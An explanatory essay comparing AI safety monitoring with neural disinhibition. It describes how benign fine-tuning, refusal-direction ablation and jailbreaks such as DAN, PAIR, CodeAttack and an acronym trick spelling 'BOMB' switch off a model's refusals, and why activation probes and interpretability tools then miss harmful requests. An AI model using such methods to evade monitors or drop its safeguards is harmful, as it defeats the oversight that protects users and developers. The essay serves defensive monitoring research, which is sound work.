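# Monitoring for harmful AI behaviour caused by switching off safety features

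## Internal monitors and the signals they can miss

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its answer from them. An internal monitor checks those numbers while the model is working and raises an alarm when a worrying pattern appears, such as the one associated with a request for help in a cyberattack. Developers also train their models to withhold harmful answers, usually by refusing. A model can therefore give a harmful answer because something inside it promotes that answer more strongly, or because whatever was suppressing the answer stops working. A monitor built to detect stronger promotion may have nothing to detect in the second case.

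Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, refuses a request for instructions on how to rob a bank. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained the model a little further on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. It then answered the same request with a numbered plan that began with research into the bank's security. The original model still refused after the same amount of training on mathematical word problems.

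Before the extra training, Cao and colleagues had fitted monitors to the models: small classifiers that score a request for harmfulness from the model's internal numbers. They then applied these classifiers, unchanged, to 138 further-trained versions of eight models. At the last word of the request, the classifiers separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in every version. A chat program adds a few fixed symbols after the request to hand the turn to the model. At the last of these, the classifiers missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the 84 versions whose refusals had weakened. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 the average harmful one, the bank robbery request fell from 1.02 to 0.52 at that symbol, while harmless requests stayed where they were. The classifiers had relied there partly on a signal that faded along with the refusals.

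### Activations, features and probes

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each of its layers, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long, called the activations. A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents a recognisable concept or function, such as talk of weapons or an apology about to begin. Sometimes a feature is a single neuron, but often it is a direction, meaning a fixed weighting of the whole list, and the feature is more active the further the activations point that way.

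To find features without naming them in advance, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which splits the activations into a very large number of features. Each feature has a value of zero or above, and few are active at once. A transcoder applies the same idea to the step from a layer's input to its output. The largest transcoder trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) had 30 million features, of which only about a hundred are typically active at any one token.

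A probe is much simpler. Its builder collects activations from examples with known labels, harmful and harmless, and fits one weight for each number in the list. A new input with activations x then gets the score

s = w · x + b

where w · x means multiplying every activation by its weight and adding up the results, and b is a constant. The monitor raises an alarm if s is above a chosen threshold. A request has many tokens, so the builder must also decide how to combine them. The plain linear probe in Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, averages over all of them, and a variant keeps only the highest-scoring ones, so that a short harmful passage does not wash out in a long document. Since the model has to compute its activations anyway, a probe costs almost nothing to run, one reason Google now uses probes in its deployed Gemini models. As early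 as 2024, *Activation Monitoring* reported that simple probes could compete with strong text classifiers in accuracy.

Raising a monitor's alarm threshold lowers both its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and its recall, which is the share of harmful inputs it flags. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set every monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary user prompts, then measured recall on harmful requests. At that rate, a service receiving a million harmless requests a day would have 10,000 false alarms a day. Thresholds therefore tend to be high, so a signal that weakens only slightly can fall below them.

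### A small model of drive and protection

Driving features push the model towards a harmful output, and protective features hold that output back. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer whenever the total activity of its driving features (drive) is greater than the total activity of its protective features (protection).

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever drive exceeds protection, and an alarm sounds when drive reaches 4. A request with drive at 2 and protection at 5 gives a difference of −3, so the model refuses. If an attacker raises drive to 6, the difference becomes 1 and the model gives the harmful answer, but the alarm sounds. If the attacker instead cuts protection to 0, the difference is 2, which is larger than in the first attack, but the alarm stays silent because drive is still 2. Lowering the alarm threshold doesn't solve the problem, because without protection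 any drive above zero is enough to produce the harmful answer. Neuroscientists call this kind of release disinhibition, and it is an ordinary way for brains to start an action.

Language models seem to have one more step, a harm reading that protection against harmful requests responds to. This reading is how harmful the activations represent a request to be, as opposed to whether the model will refuse it. There is fairly good evidence that it is separate from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction for each and tested them by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to see what changes. Adding the harm direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the judgment of harm. The two steps also came at different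 depths in the multilingual model that *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined. The contrast between harmful and harmless requests peaked at layer 9, while the change that accompanies refusal kept growing into the late layers and pointed in an almost unrelated direction.

So let a harm reading of 5 feed the protection of 5, and put another alarm on the harm reading, set at 3.

| Situation | Harm reading | Protection | Drive | Model's response | Alarm on drive | Alarm on harm reading |
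|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal | 5 | 5 | 2 | refuses | silent | sounds |
| Drive raised | 5 | 5 | 6 | harmful answer | sounds | sounds |
| Protection cut | 5 | 0 | 2 | harmful answer | silent | sounds |
| Harm reading cut | 0 | 0 | 2 | harmful answer | silent | silent |

Suppression, meaning anything that lowers a feature's activity, disables the alarm on the harm reading only if it acts at or before that step. Suppression at a later step lets the harmful answer through but leaves the alarm working. The bank robbery example comes close to the "protection cut" row, since the harm reading at the end of the request survived the training that weakened refusal. However, the alarm also goes off when the model refuses normally, so it detects harmful requests but can't show by itself whether the later safeguard still works.

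In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B before it began to answer three jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). DAN, which gives the model a persona to play, lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. PAIR, which has another model reword the request until it works, lowered the harm signal but not the refusal signal. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as computer code, lowered both. A monitor that checks the harm signal only while the model reads the prompt should therefore catch DAN but is likely to miss PAIR and CodeAttack. Chua and colleagues also found that harm recognition came back during the answer, strongly for DAN and PAIR and more weakly for CodeAttack.

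Upstream harm readings are also not especially accurate. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 38 ways of reading harm from activations on 15 models, using requests reworded to look unlike the training examples. Readings taken at the end of the request were largely independent of whether the model went on to refuse, which is desirable in a monitor. But in every model, a classifier that only weighs words and word pairs ranked harm better than Latent Guard, the monitor that Zhao and colleagues built on their harm direction. Reading harm upstream protects a monitor against suppression downstream, but not against a request whose wording keeps the harm reading low to begin with.

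### How a safeguard goes quiet, and who can cause it

A protection of zero can have several causes, and they call for different degrees of access to the model.

The safeguard may have been removed. The best-known case involves the refusal direction, which separates activations on requests the model refuses from those on requests it answers. Anyone who has a model's weights can edit this direction out. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, did this to the open model OLMo-3 as an ablation, a test of what depends on the removed part. The refusal rate on the test set fell from 25% to zero, while the model's score on judging right from wrong hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). The paper also found that OLMo-3's representation of moral content forms early in training, during the long first phase on general text. Refusal develops later, in the phase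 that turns the raw model into an assistant, and uses a direction along which activations otherwise vary very little. These differences may partly explain why refusal is easy to remove without much effect on moral judgement.

Training can weaken a safeguard without removing it. A customer who pays a provider to fine-tune a model, or train it further, on the customer's own data may weaken its refusals unintentionally, as the Alpaca example shows. In Cao and colleagues' tests on their seven main models, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 lightweight fine-tunes that used it, whereas mathematics and medical questions mostly did not. A customer can also weaken refusals deliberately by training the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, though Zhao and colleagues found that even this barely changes the harm reading. The developer's own later training could also weaken refusals.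 In all these cases, it is unclear whether training shrank the protective features or strengthened something that suppresses them. Cao and colleagues measured what a probe could read, which does not distinguish between the two.

Sometimes a request activates an intact protective feature, but other features suppress it. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) measured how strongly the input pushes a feature up and how strongly other active features push it down, both of which can be computed even when the feature is inactive. They took requests that a model had refused and used PAIR, an automated jailbreak method, to reword them until the model complied. In Qwen3-1.7B, the downward push on one safety feature quadrupled and the feature's activity fell from 59.6 to 11.9. That fall could be a side effect of the rewording, so they also kept the original wording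 and amplified only the suppressing features. Amplifying these to eight times their normal strength turned 29% of refusals into compliance, compared with 5% for random features from the same layers. On successful jailbreaks, weakening the suppressing features rarely brought the refusal back, and neither did restoring a single safety feature. Refusal seems to depend on many features at once, which is a problem for monitoring only one of them.

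Chua and colleagues found the refusal signal still active under PAIR, while Swain and Dutta found that PAIR suppressed individual refusal-related features. These results may be compatible, because the models differ and a single direction can stay active while some of the features behind refusal are suppressed, but nobody has run both measurements on the same prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) found that suppression of safety features did not predict whether a jailbreak succeeded. In one failed attack, the suppressed features were related to recipes, and the model still refused. Swain and Dutta had chosen features whose removal was known to change the answer, which probably explains much of the difference. Many features become inactive whenever a prompt changes, so a monitor that treated every such change as a warning would raise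 too many false alarms.

Finally, the safeguard may not trigger at all. Karne rewrote harmful requests to hint at their aim instead of stating it, and the model's harm reading and refusal signal both dropped. This can happen without another feature suppressing either signal, because the request doesn't register as harmful enough. A prompt alone can cause both this and the suppression that Swain and Dutta observed under PAIR.

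A monitor that can detect a missing refusal direction protects nobody if the person who removed the direction can also delete the monitor, as someone running a downloaded open model on their own machine can. It can still help when one party changes the model and another runs the monitor. For example, a provider who fine-tunes a model on a customer's data still controls the servers, as Cao and colleagues assume, and a company could host a model that somebody else has edited. A developer whose own training has eroded a safeguard also has good reason to want to know. Prompt attacks don't put the monitor at risk of deletion either, since a user who only types prompts can't change the weights or the monitor.

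### Why interpretability tools favour active features

Interpretability research tries to explain what a model computes by examining its internals. Many of its tools have trouble detecting an inactive safeguard because of how they are designed.

An SAE or transcoder feature cannot go below zero, so its recorded activity can be the same whether it was suppressed or never triggered. Suppose a feature switches on only when its total input exceeds 2. In one prompt, the request pushes it up by 6 and other features push it down by 5, so the total is 1 and the tool records a zero. The tool also records a zero for a prompt where the request pushes the feature up by only 0.5 and nothing pushes it down. According to Swain and Dutta, roughly 99% of features are at zero on any given prompt, so a suppressed safety feature is recorded the same way as an enormous number of features that have no bearing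 on the request.

Attribution graphs have the same problem. Each graph shows which features influenced which others as the model produced a particular output word, and by default it includes only active features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) met this limit in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* when they studied a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt asked the model to join the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make one. The model wrote "BOMB", gave some information about ingredients, and refused only when it started a new sentence. The graphs for the first words after "BOMB" showed the influence of copying and grammar, but no strong path towards a refusal. They could not show why the refusal features had failed to activate, because the graphs mostly left those features out.

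The researchers made more progress by guessing that the model had registered a bomb and a request for instructions without connecting the two. When they forced a "make a bomb" feature on at the word "BOMB", features for harmful requests became active and the model could refuse immediately. This suggests that the model had a safeguard that nothing had triggered. The researchers needed a hypothesis and an experiment to find this out, and a monitor running on live traffic has no opportunity for either.

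Ameisen and colleagues, who developed the graphs, list this among their method's limitations. A researcher can add an inactive feature to a graph by hand, but has to know which one to add among tens of millions. They suggest comparing pairs of similar prompts and concentrating on features active in at least one of the two, or searching for features that would become active if a single other feature were removed. Maps of the connections in the model as a whole, instead of prompt by prompt, are full of meaningless connections. Keeping only the links between features that are active together is a tempting way to clean up these maps, but it would remove the inhibitory links, since a feature that reliably silences another is rarely active at the same time as it.

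This bias predates language-model monitoring. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) described it in networks that classify pictures. Researchers usually explain a feature by showing the images that excite it most. The images that inhibit it most are less useful, because these networks set negative values to zero, so how far below zero a feature falls has no effect on the network. The paper proposed looking at images that strongly excite and strongly inhibit a feature at the same time. For example, a banana detector needs inhibition to keep duck bills from setting it off. The approach has a weakness that also applies to language models. Networks pack many unrelated features into the same numbers, which can produce the same mixture of positive and negative influences without any meaningful inhibition.

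### What a probe can learn from a drop

A probe, however, can raise its score, s = w · x + b, when a signal falls, because its weights can be negative. The raw activations it usually reads can be negative too. In the small model, a probe with a weight of +1 on drive, a weight of −1 on protection and a threshold of zero would compute drive minus protection and flag exactly the cases in which a harmful answer appears.

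Whether a probe ends up with such weights depends on its training examples. Suppose the builder has harmless requests, with drive and protection both at 0, and harmful requests that the model refuses, with drive at 2 and protection at 5. A simple method uses the difference between the two groups' averages as the weights, which gives 2 for drive and 5 for protection, and sets the threshold halfway between their average scores. Refused requests score 2 × 2 + 5 × 5 = 29 and harmless ones score 0, so the threshold is 14.5 and the probe classifies every example correctly. If protection is then cut to 0 while drive stays at 2, the score drops to 4 and the probe raises no alarm, because its weights make an active safeguard the main sign of danger.

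Mishra and colleagues describe any harm monitor's score as a mixture of a judgment about the request and the model's plan to refuse it. A score that mostly follows the plan cannot catch a harmful request the model is fully willing to answer. Just before the answer begins, their probes and other readers caught 44% of harmful requests, against 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false-positive rate. However, this gain followed each model's own decision to refuse, and some of it came from refusals in unusual words that the automatic check had counted as answers.

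The remedy would be to train monitors on examples in which the safeguard is already down. The activations often seem to still contain the information a monitor needs. When the frozen probe of Cao and colleagues missed 39% of harmful requests, a randomly chosen harmful request still scored above a randomly chosen harmless one at least 98% of the time, so a new threshold would have separated them well. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, deleted the direction a probe was reading, fitted a new probe to the altered activations, and recovered the original accuracy in every case. But somebody has to know that a new threshold or probe is needed and have examples of the altered state to fit it on.

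A low reading is also hard to interpret when low readings are normal. A refusal feature is close to zero on almost every recipe or homework question, so a probe cannot flag a low reading as suspicious unless it also detects a sign of harm or drive. A protective feature that is on by default is easier to monitor, because a low reading is then unusual.

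## How brains release behaviour by removing inhibition

The brain circuit that controls rapid eye movements has a protective inhibitory signal that is on by default. Neuroscientists have recorded, blocked and strengthened this signal since the early 1980s, which gives unusually direct evidence that a movement can start because inhibition stops. Fear is a harder case because its inhibition is learned and appears only in response to something that used to be frightening.

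### The brake on eye movements

Monkeys and people look around in saccades, quick jumps of both eyes from one point to another. The immediate command for a saccade comes from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure laid out as a map of directions. Cells in its intermediate layer fire a burst of spikes just before the eyes jump to the place those cells represent. The colliculus on each side of the brain controls jumps toward the opposite side.

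The colliculus receives a large input from the substantia nigra pars reticulata (the "nigra" below), an output station of the basal ganglia. The basal ganglia are a group of deep brain structures that help to choose and start movements. Nigral output cells fire continuously. *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output* (Humphries, 2025) gives typical rates of around 60 spikes a second in primates and 30 in rodents. All of these cells release GABA, a chemical that makes the receiving cell less likely to fire, so they constantly inhibit the colliculus, even while the animal sits still.

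For a saccade to the right, the cortex sends signals about the target to the left colliculus, but steady inhibition from the nigra keeps the cells there from bursting. The cortex also excites cells in the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, where the basal ganglia receive input. These cells are mostly silent at rest, but when some of them fire, they release GABA onto nigral cells, which pause. The colliculus cells can then respond to excitation they may have been receiving all along, and their burst moves the eyes. *Role of the Basal Ganglia in the Control of Purposive Saccadic Eye Movements* (Hikosaka, Takikawa and Kawagoe, 2000) describes the steady inhibition as selecting which of the many signals from the cortex lead to a purposeful movement.

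Okihide Hikosaka and Robert Wurtz worked out much of this in a series of papers from 1983, *Visual and oculomotor functions of monkey substantia nigra pars reticulata*. They recorded single cells in monkeys trained to stare at a spot of light and then look at a target when the spot went out. Many nigral cells slowed or stopped firing before a saccade to the opposite side. To check that these cells connected to the colliculus, the researchers stimulated the colliculus electrically and looked for spikes travelling backwards along the fibres to the nigra. The fall in nigral firing nearly mirrored the burst in the colliculus. In one task, the target flashed briefly and the monkey later had to look at where it had been. Some cells paused before these saccades but not before saccades to a target that was still visible. The review *Eye movement is controlled by basal ganglia-induced GABAergic inhibition*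 (1989) likewise reports that many nigral cells pause only when the saccade is intentional.

A mirror image is only a correlation, so Hikosaka and Wurtz tested for a causal link by injecting drugs (*Modification of saccadic eye movements by GABA-related substances*, 1985). Muscimol silences cells by imitating GABA, while bicuculline protects them from inhibition by blocking GABA. The table combines results from the 1989 review with the effect of bicuculline in the nigra, as described in *Circuits within the Basal Ganglia System* (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, 2001).

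| Injection site | Muscimol (imitates GABA) | Bicuculline (blocks GABA) |
|---|---|---|
| Superior colliculus | Saccades to the opposite side come late, fall short and slow down, then stop altogether | The monkey makes repeated saccades that it cannot suppress |
| Substantia nigra | The monkey makes repeated saccades that it cannot suppress | Saccades become fewer and slower |

Each drug has opposite effects in the two places, as expected if the nigra inhibits the colliculus. Muscimol in the nigra is the most informative of the four injections. Its only direct effect is to quieten cells, yet the monkey cannot stop moving its eyes. Monkeys with this injection also had trouble with the memory task, because they tended to look at the flash immediately instead of waiting.

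Experiments on rats traced the first half of the chain. The review *Cervical Dystonia* cites an experiment in which stimulating the nigra briefly inhibited the colliculus cells that project to the spinal cord. In *Disinhibition as a basic process in the expression of striatal functions* (1985), Chevalier, Vacher and colleagues started one step earlier, activating cells in the striatum with glutamate, an excitatory chemical. Nigral cells fell silent, and output cells in the colliculus fired vigorously. In a companion paper, Deniau and Chevalier found the same sequence in a part of the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. They argued that disinhibition is the basic way in which the striatum affects behaviour.

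Their account also treats the pause as permissive, meaning that it lets the colliculus respond but doesn't determine what it responds to. A pause without excitatory input should therefore produce little or no response.

Someone who recorded from the nigra and counted only increases in firing would have found nothing before these saccades, and might have concluded that the nigra plays no part in them. Recording from the colliculus, they would have seen the burst and could have used it to predict the movement, though only a few hundredths of a second ahead. The burst looks like the result of new excitation, but the injections show that removing inhibition is enough to produce it. Someone who mistook the cause would look for an excitatory input to cut and would not restore the lost inhibition.

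### Failures further upstream

Activity at the start of a chain of connections excites the end if the number of inhibitory links is even, and inhibits it if the number is odd. The route from the striatum through the substantia nigra to the superior colliculus, which neuroscientists call the direct pathway, has two inhibitory links, so activity in the striatum promotes movement.

There is also an indirect pathway, in which striatal cells inhibit the external globus pallidus, which inhibits the subthalamic nucleus, which excites the nigra, which inhibits the colliculus. Because the number of inhibitory links is odd (three), activity in these striatal cells increases inhibition of the colliculus.

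Several diseases disrupt this longer chain at different points. Damage to the subthalamic nucleus destroys cells that excite the brake, causing hemiballismus, in which the limbs make violent involuntary movements. In Huntington's disease, Purves and colleagues explain, the striatal cells at the start of the indirect pathway degenerate. The external pallidus becomes overactive, the subthalamic nucleus becomes less active, and the brake weakens, which leads to the dance-like movements of the disease. In Parkinson's disease, the loss of dopamine cells makes the brake too strong, so movements are hard to start. Monkeys with a drug-induced version of Parkinson's disease start movements more easily after a lesion of the subthalamic nucleus, as expected from the wiring.

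Counting increases in activity would work better for Huntington's disease than for a saccade, because one structure, the external pallidus, is more active than normal. But its cells are inhibitory and three connections away from the colliculus, so someone who didn't know how the structures are linked could infer very little about movement from the increase.

### Evidence against a simple off switch

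Pauses are only part of how the nigra works. Many nigral cells fire more during behaviour, and according to Humphries these increases are as closely timed to actions as the decreases are. He also points out that cells acting only as off switches could convey little information. A mouse has between 13 and 154 target cells for every nigral cell, depending on the method of estimation. A group of b nigral cells that can each be only on or off has 2^b possible states. Allowing each cell to fire above its usual rate as well raises this to 3^b, which is more than 5 × 10^47 for 100 cells.

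Humphries suggests that each nigral cell inhibits a broad region of the area it projects to. In one of his simulations, the colliculus is a grid of 20 by 20 places, and each nigral cell inhibits one row or column. To allow a movement to one place, the cells for its row and column pause together. This also partly releases a second possible target in the same column, so the cells for that target's row fire more to keep it inhibited.

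This would make monitoring much harder. If 40 nigral cells each fire at 60 spikes a second, the total is 2,400. If two of them stop and two others double their rate, the total is still 2,400, although one movement has been released. An observer tracking only the total inhibition would see no change. Humphries's simulations show that such a scheme could work, but not that brains use it. He knew of no convincing data on one of his main predictions, that each cell's response should hardly vary when the animal repeats the same action.

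Recordings from mice raise a more direct challenge. Doykos, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Correlates of head-fixed orienting movements in mouse superior colliculus and substantia nigra*, trained mice with their heads held still to turn a wheel with their forepaws, which moved a bar to the centre of a screen. Of 120 nigral cells whose firing changed with the movement, 105 fired more. In a similar dataset from the International Brain Laboratory, 91 of 125 fired more. Most movement-related cells in the colliculus also fired more. The researchers also examined 2,724 pairs of cells, one in each structure, and found none in which one cell's activity reliably fell as the other's rose.

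These results don't overturn the monkey experiments. The animals turned a wheel with their paws instead of making saccades, and only 6 of the 66 nigral cells tested were found to project to the colliculus. The counts of rising and falling cells compare the whole movement with a period of stillness, so a cell that paused briefly before the movement and then fired hard would count as rising. Doykos and colleagues also corrected for activity that tracked the movement in both cells before comparing each pair, which may have removed the mirror-image pattern that Hikosaka and Wurtz described. Still, if every orienting movement required a strong pause in the nigra, more of these cells should have shown one.

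Increased activity in the nigra can also produce behaviour. *Bidirectional Control of Orienting Behavior by the Substantia Nigra Pars Reticulata* (Hormigo, Zhou and Castro-Alamancos, 2021) used different patterns of light flashes to excite or inhibit cells in the nigra on one side of a mouse's brain. Inhibiting them turned the head away from that side, much as muscimol sends a monkey's eyes to the opposite side. Exciting them turned the head towards that side. This is probably because the two halves of the brain compete, so stronger inhibition of one colliculus gives the other the advantage. However, the whiskers moved differently in the two cases, which suggests that the turns were not simply mirror images.

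The evidence that a pause in inhibition releases movement is strong for saccades in monkeys, but much weaker for animal movement in general.

### Inhibitory cells that silence other inhibitory cells

In the cortex, the brain's wrinkled outer layer, most neurons are excitatory and a minority are inhibitory. Some inhibitory neurons mainly inhibit other inhibitory neurons, so they can release nearby excitatory neurons from inhibition.

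*A disinhibitory microcircuit for associative fear learning in the auditory cortex* (Letzkus, Wolff and colleagues, 2011) describes such a circuit. The researchers taught mice to fear a sound by following it with a foot shock. The shock released acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, in the auditory cortex, which excited inhibitory cells in the outermost layer. Those cells inhibited a second group of inhibitory cells just below, called parvalbumin cells after a protein they contain, which normally inhibit excitatory cells. Freed from that inhibition, the excitatory cells could respond more strongly while the mice were learning to link the sound with the shock. When the researchers kept the inhibition in place, using drugs in some experiments and light in others, the mice did not learn to fear the sound.

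Pi, Hangya and colleagues (2013), in *Cortical interneurons that specialize in disinhibitory control*, identified another group, the VIP cells. Activating them with light in awake mice briefly suppressed most cells of one inhibitory type and some parvalbumin cells, and some excitatory cells became more responsive. When the mice had to tell sounds apart in a task, both rewards and punishments strongly activated the VIP cells.

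Counting increases in activity would detect something here, because the release begins with VIP cells switching on. These cells make up only a few per cent of the cortex. They are also inhibitory, so an observer who knew their type but not their targets would take the increase as a sign of more restraint. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the group of features that Swain and Dutta found to suppress refusal-related features. A monitor could in principle watch that group for an increase, which is easier than watching for a fall, if its builder knew which features to watch.

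### Fear that returns after extinction

Fear conditioning pairs a neutral signal, usually a tone, with a mild electric shock. A rat soon freezes when it hears the tone. If the tone then sounds many times with no shock, the freezing fades, a process called extinction. Several simple changes can bring the fear back, which suggests that the rat has not forgotten what the tone meant.

Extinguished fear can return when the animal changes place. In *Contextual control of the extinction of conditioned fear* (1979), Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles conditioned rats to fear a signal in one chamber, then extinguished the fear in another that looked and smelled different. Back in the first chamber, the rats feared the signal again without any further shocks. This is called renewal. Bouton's later review, *Context and behavioral processes in extinction* (2004), describes how renewal can also happen in a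 third chamber, where the rat has experienced neither conditioning nor extinction. This means that the fear carries over to new places better than the extinction does. Fear can also return simply because time has passed, or after a few shocks without the signal.

The original learning must have survived in all these cases, since nothing in the tests could have taught it again. Extinction seems to add a second memory that inhibits the first and depends more on the surroundings.

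Part of that second memory involves the infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of a rat's brain. In *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in the recovery of extinguished fear* (2000), Quirk, Russo and colleagues damaged this region and its surroundings before conditioning. The rats learned the fear and extinguished it normally within the session. By the next day most of their fear had returned, compared with only about a quarter in undamaged rats.

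*Neurons in medial prefrontal cortex signal memory for fear extinction* (Milad and Quirk, 2002) then reported recordings from infralimbic cells in rats. The cells did not respond to the tone during conditioning or extinction, but they did the next day, and the rats with the largest increase in response froze the least. In a second experiment, the researchers paired the tone with brief electrical stimulation of the infralimbic cortex in rats that had learned to fear the tone but had no extinction training. These rats froze very little, as if they had undergone extinction.

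Unlike the brake in the nigra, this one is engaged only some of the time. Infralimbic cells respond when a rat hears an extinguished tone and remembers that it is safe. Most of the time there is no tone and therefore no response, so a monitor can learn something from a missing response only while the tone is sounding. Refusal features in language models are similar because they are quiet on ordinary requests.

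An observer could also monitor the fear itself. Herry, Ciocchi and colleagues (2008), in *Switching on and off fear by distinct neuronal circuits*, found two sets of cells in the mouse amygdala, a region central to fear. One set responded to the tone after conditioning and the other after extinction. When they moved the mice back to the original place and the fear returned, the first set responded again and the second set stopped. A monitor on the first set would therefore have detected the fear returning without any knowledge of the brake.

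### When extinction seems to erase

Extinction does not always leave the original fear intact. Kim and Richardson (2007), in *A developmental dissociation of context and GABA effects on extinguished fear in rats*, found renewal in rats about 24 days old but not in rats a week younger. Gogolla, Caroni and colleagues (2009) proposed a physical reason in *Perineuronal nets protect fear memories from erasure*. A mesh of molecules forms around certain cells in a mouse's amygdala at about the age when extinguished fears start to come back. When the researchers dissolved this mesh in adult mice and then conditioned them, extinction permanently removed the fear, as it does in very young animals.

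The timing of the training may matter too. In *Extinction-Reconsolidation Boundaries*, Monfils, Cowansage and colleagues (2009) played adult rats the tone once, waited ten minutes or an hour, and then began extinction. The fear did not return with time, in the original place, or after a reminder shock. The proposed explanation is that recalling a memory makes it changeable for a few hours, so extinction alters the fear memory itself. But the result has been difficult to reproduce. Luyten and Beckers (2017) did not find the effect in a preregistered direct replication in rats.

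If a fear returns even once, that proves the memory survived. Failing to revive it is weaker evidence of erasure, because the experiment may not have tried the right place, delay or reminder. The experiments on young animals are the most convincing evidence of erasure, because several ways of reviving the fear failed and the mesh offers a plausible mechanism. The difference matters for preventing the behaviour, because a fear that is inhibited rather than erased can return if the inhibition fails. The same question arises for language models when further training restores knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove.

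### Why recordings miss a fall

A cell's firing rate can increase many times over, but it can't fall below zero. A fall is therefore easier to see in a cell that was more active beforehand.

A nigral cell firing at 60 spikes a second produces about six spikes in a tenth of a second. If spikes came at random moments, the chance of seeing none in that time would be e^−6, or about 0.25%, so an empty tenth of a second is good evidence of a pause. Steady cells fire more regularly than that, which makes the evidence even better. For a cell that fires once a second, the chance is e^−0.1, or about 90%, so complete silence over that time looks almost the same as normal activity. A jump to 60 spikes a second in the same cell would be easy to detect.

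A scientist can repeat the same event and average the results. Over 100 repetitions, the quiet cell would normally produce about ten spikes in that tenth of a second, so finding none would be very unlikely by chance. A monitor has to classify a single event while it is happening. It could combine readings from many cells during that event, but only if their firing tends to drop at the same time and the builder knows which cells to include.

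Many laboratories use calcium imaging instead of recording spikes directly. The cells contain a dye or protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters them, as it does with every spike. The glow fades slowly, which hides short pauses. If it fades with a time constant of half a second, a cell that stops firing for a tenth of a second keeps about 82% (e^−0.2) of its brightness, and an 18% dip can easily be lost in the noise. Cells that were already nearly silent barely dim.

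Analysis can then remove what little of a fall in activity the recording captures. *Calcium Imaging and the Curse of Negativity* (Vanwalleghem, Constantin and Scott, 2021) showed that real responses can go below the baseline and that common software often assumes they can't. This assumption affected several stages of the analysis, from identifying cells in the images to estimating when each one fired. A sparse autoencoder can lose a fall in the same way because its feature activations can't go below zero.

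Brain scans can also miss brief pauses in firing. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) follows changes in blood oxygen, which take seconds to develop, in small blocks of tissue that each contain many cells. It is unlikely to detect a pause of a tenth of a second in one group of cells, particularly when neighbouring cells are firing more. Inhibition also uses energy, and Nikos Logothetis (2008) warned in *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI* that the signal may not distinguish it from excitation. Scans can show longer and more widespread falls in activity, though. Shmuel, Augath and colleagues (2006) recorded the fMRI signal and electrical activity together in the visual cortex of monkeys, and found that sustained drops in the signal went with drops in electrical activity (*Negative functional MRI response correlates with decreases in neuronal activity in monkey visual area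 V1*).

The monkey experiments on saccades avoided nearly all of these problems. The cells fired fast and steadily, an electrode recorded each spike, the researchers knew when every saccade began, and they could test their interpretation of the pause by injecting a drug.

### Neurons and model features

The first problem with the comparison to language models is deciding what counts as an inhibitory part. Most neurons have the same kind of effect on all the cells they contact, so a neuroscientist who finds that a nigral cell releases GABA knows that it inhibits its targets. Dopamine cells in a neighbouring part of the substantia nigra are one exception. They excite one group of striatal cells and inhibit another, because the two groups have different receptors. But Purves and colleagues point out that both effects reduce the inhibition of movement.

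In a language model, this exception is the normal case. A feature affects later parts of the model through weights that may be positive or negative, so it can push some outputs up and others down at once. For example, a feature that represents a young user might make simple words more likely and explicit ones less likely. It would be protective for explicit content and driving for simple language. Features have no separate inhibitory kind that researchers could identify by inspecting a feature alone, so they have to establish its effect on each output they care about, and that effect may change with the rest of the prompt.

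Brains also have a resting baseline that models lack. Nigral cells keep firing when there is nothing to look at, so a recording made during stillness shows how strong the inhibition normally is. A model computes activations only when it has text to process. Its closest equivalent to a baseline is a feature that is active on most inputs unless something turns it off, like the features that make a model say by default that it doesn't know an answer. If a feature responds only to harmful requests, whoever builds the monitor has to work out how active it should have been on each request.

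The return of fear in animals is only partly analogous to the failure of a safeguard in a model. Fear can return when an animal changes location, much as a change in a prompt's wording or setting can leave a safeguard inactive without altering the model. Fear can also return simply because time has passed, but a model with fixed weights does not change from one day to the next.

Finally, models are much easier to record from than brains. Whoever runs a model can read every activation exactly, including those below zero, without relying on a glow that fades or blood flow that lags behind neural activity. They can also rerun the same prompt with a single feature removed, whereas Hikosaka and Wurtz had to compare different saccades made before and after an injection.

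## Default answers in language models that other features switch off

Ordinary training can give a language model a default response that other features must switch off before the model can respond differently. Researchers have traced two such circuits. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions by default until it recognises a name. Google's Gemma 3 27B answers "No" by default when someone asks whether its internal activity contains an injected thought. A failure in Claude's circuit can produce a confident false answer, but neither circuit concerns dangerous requests.

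### Declining until a name is familiar

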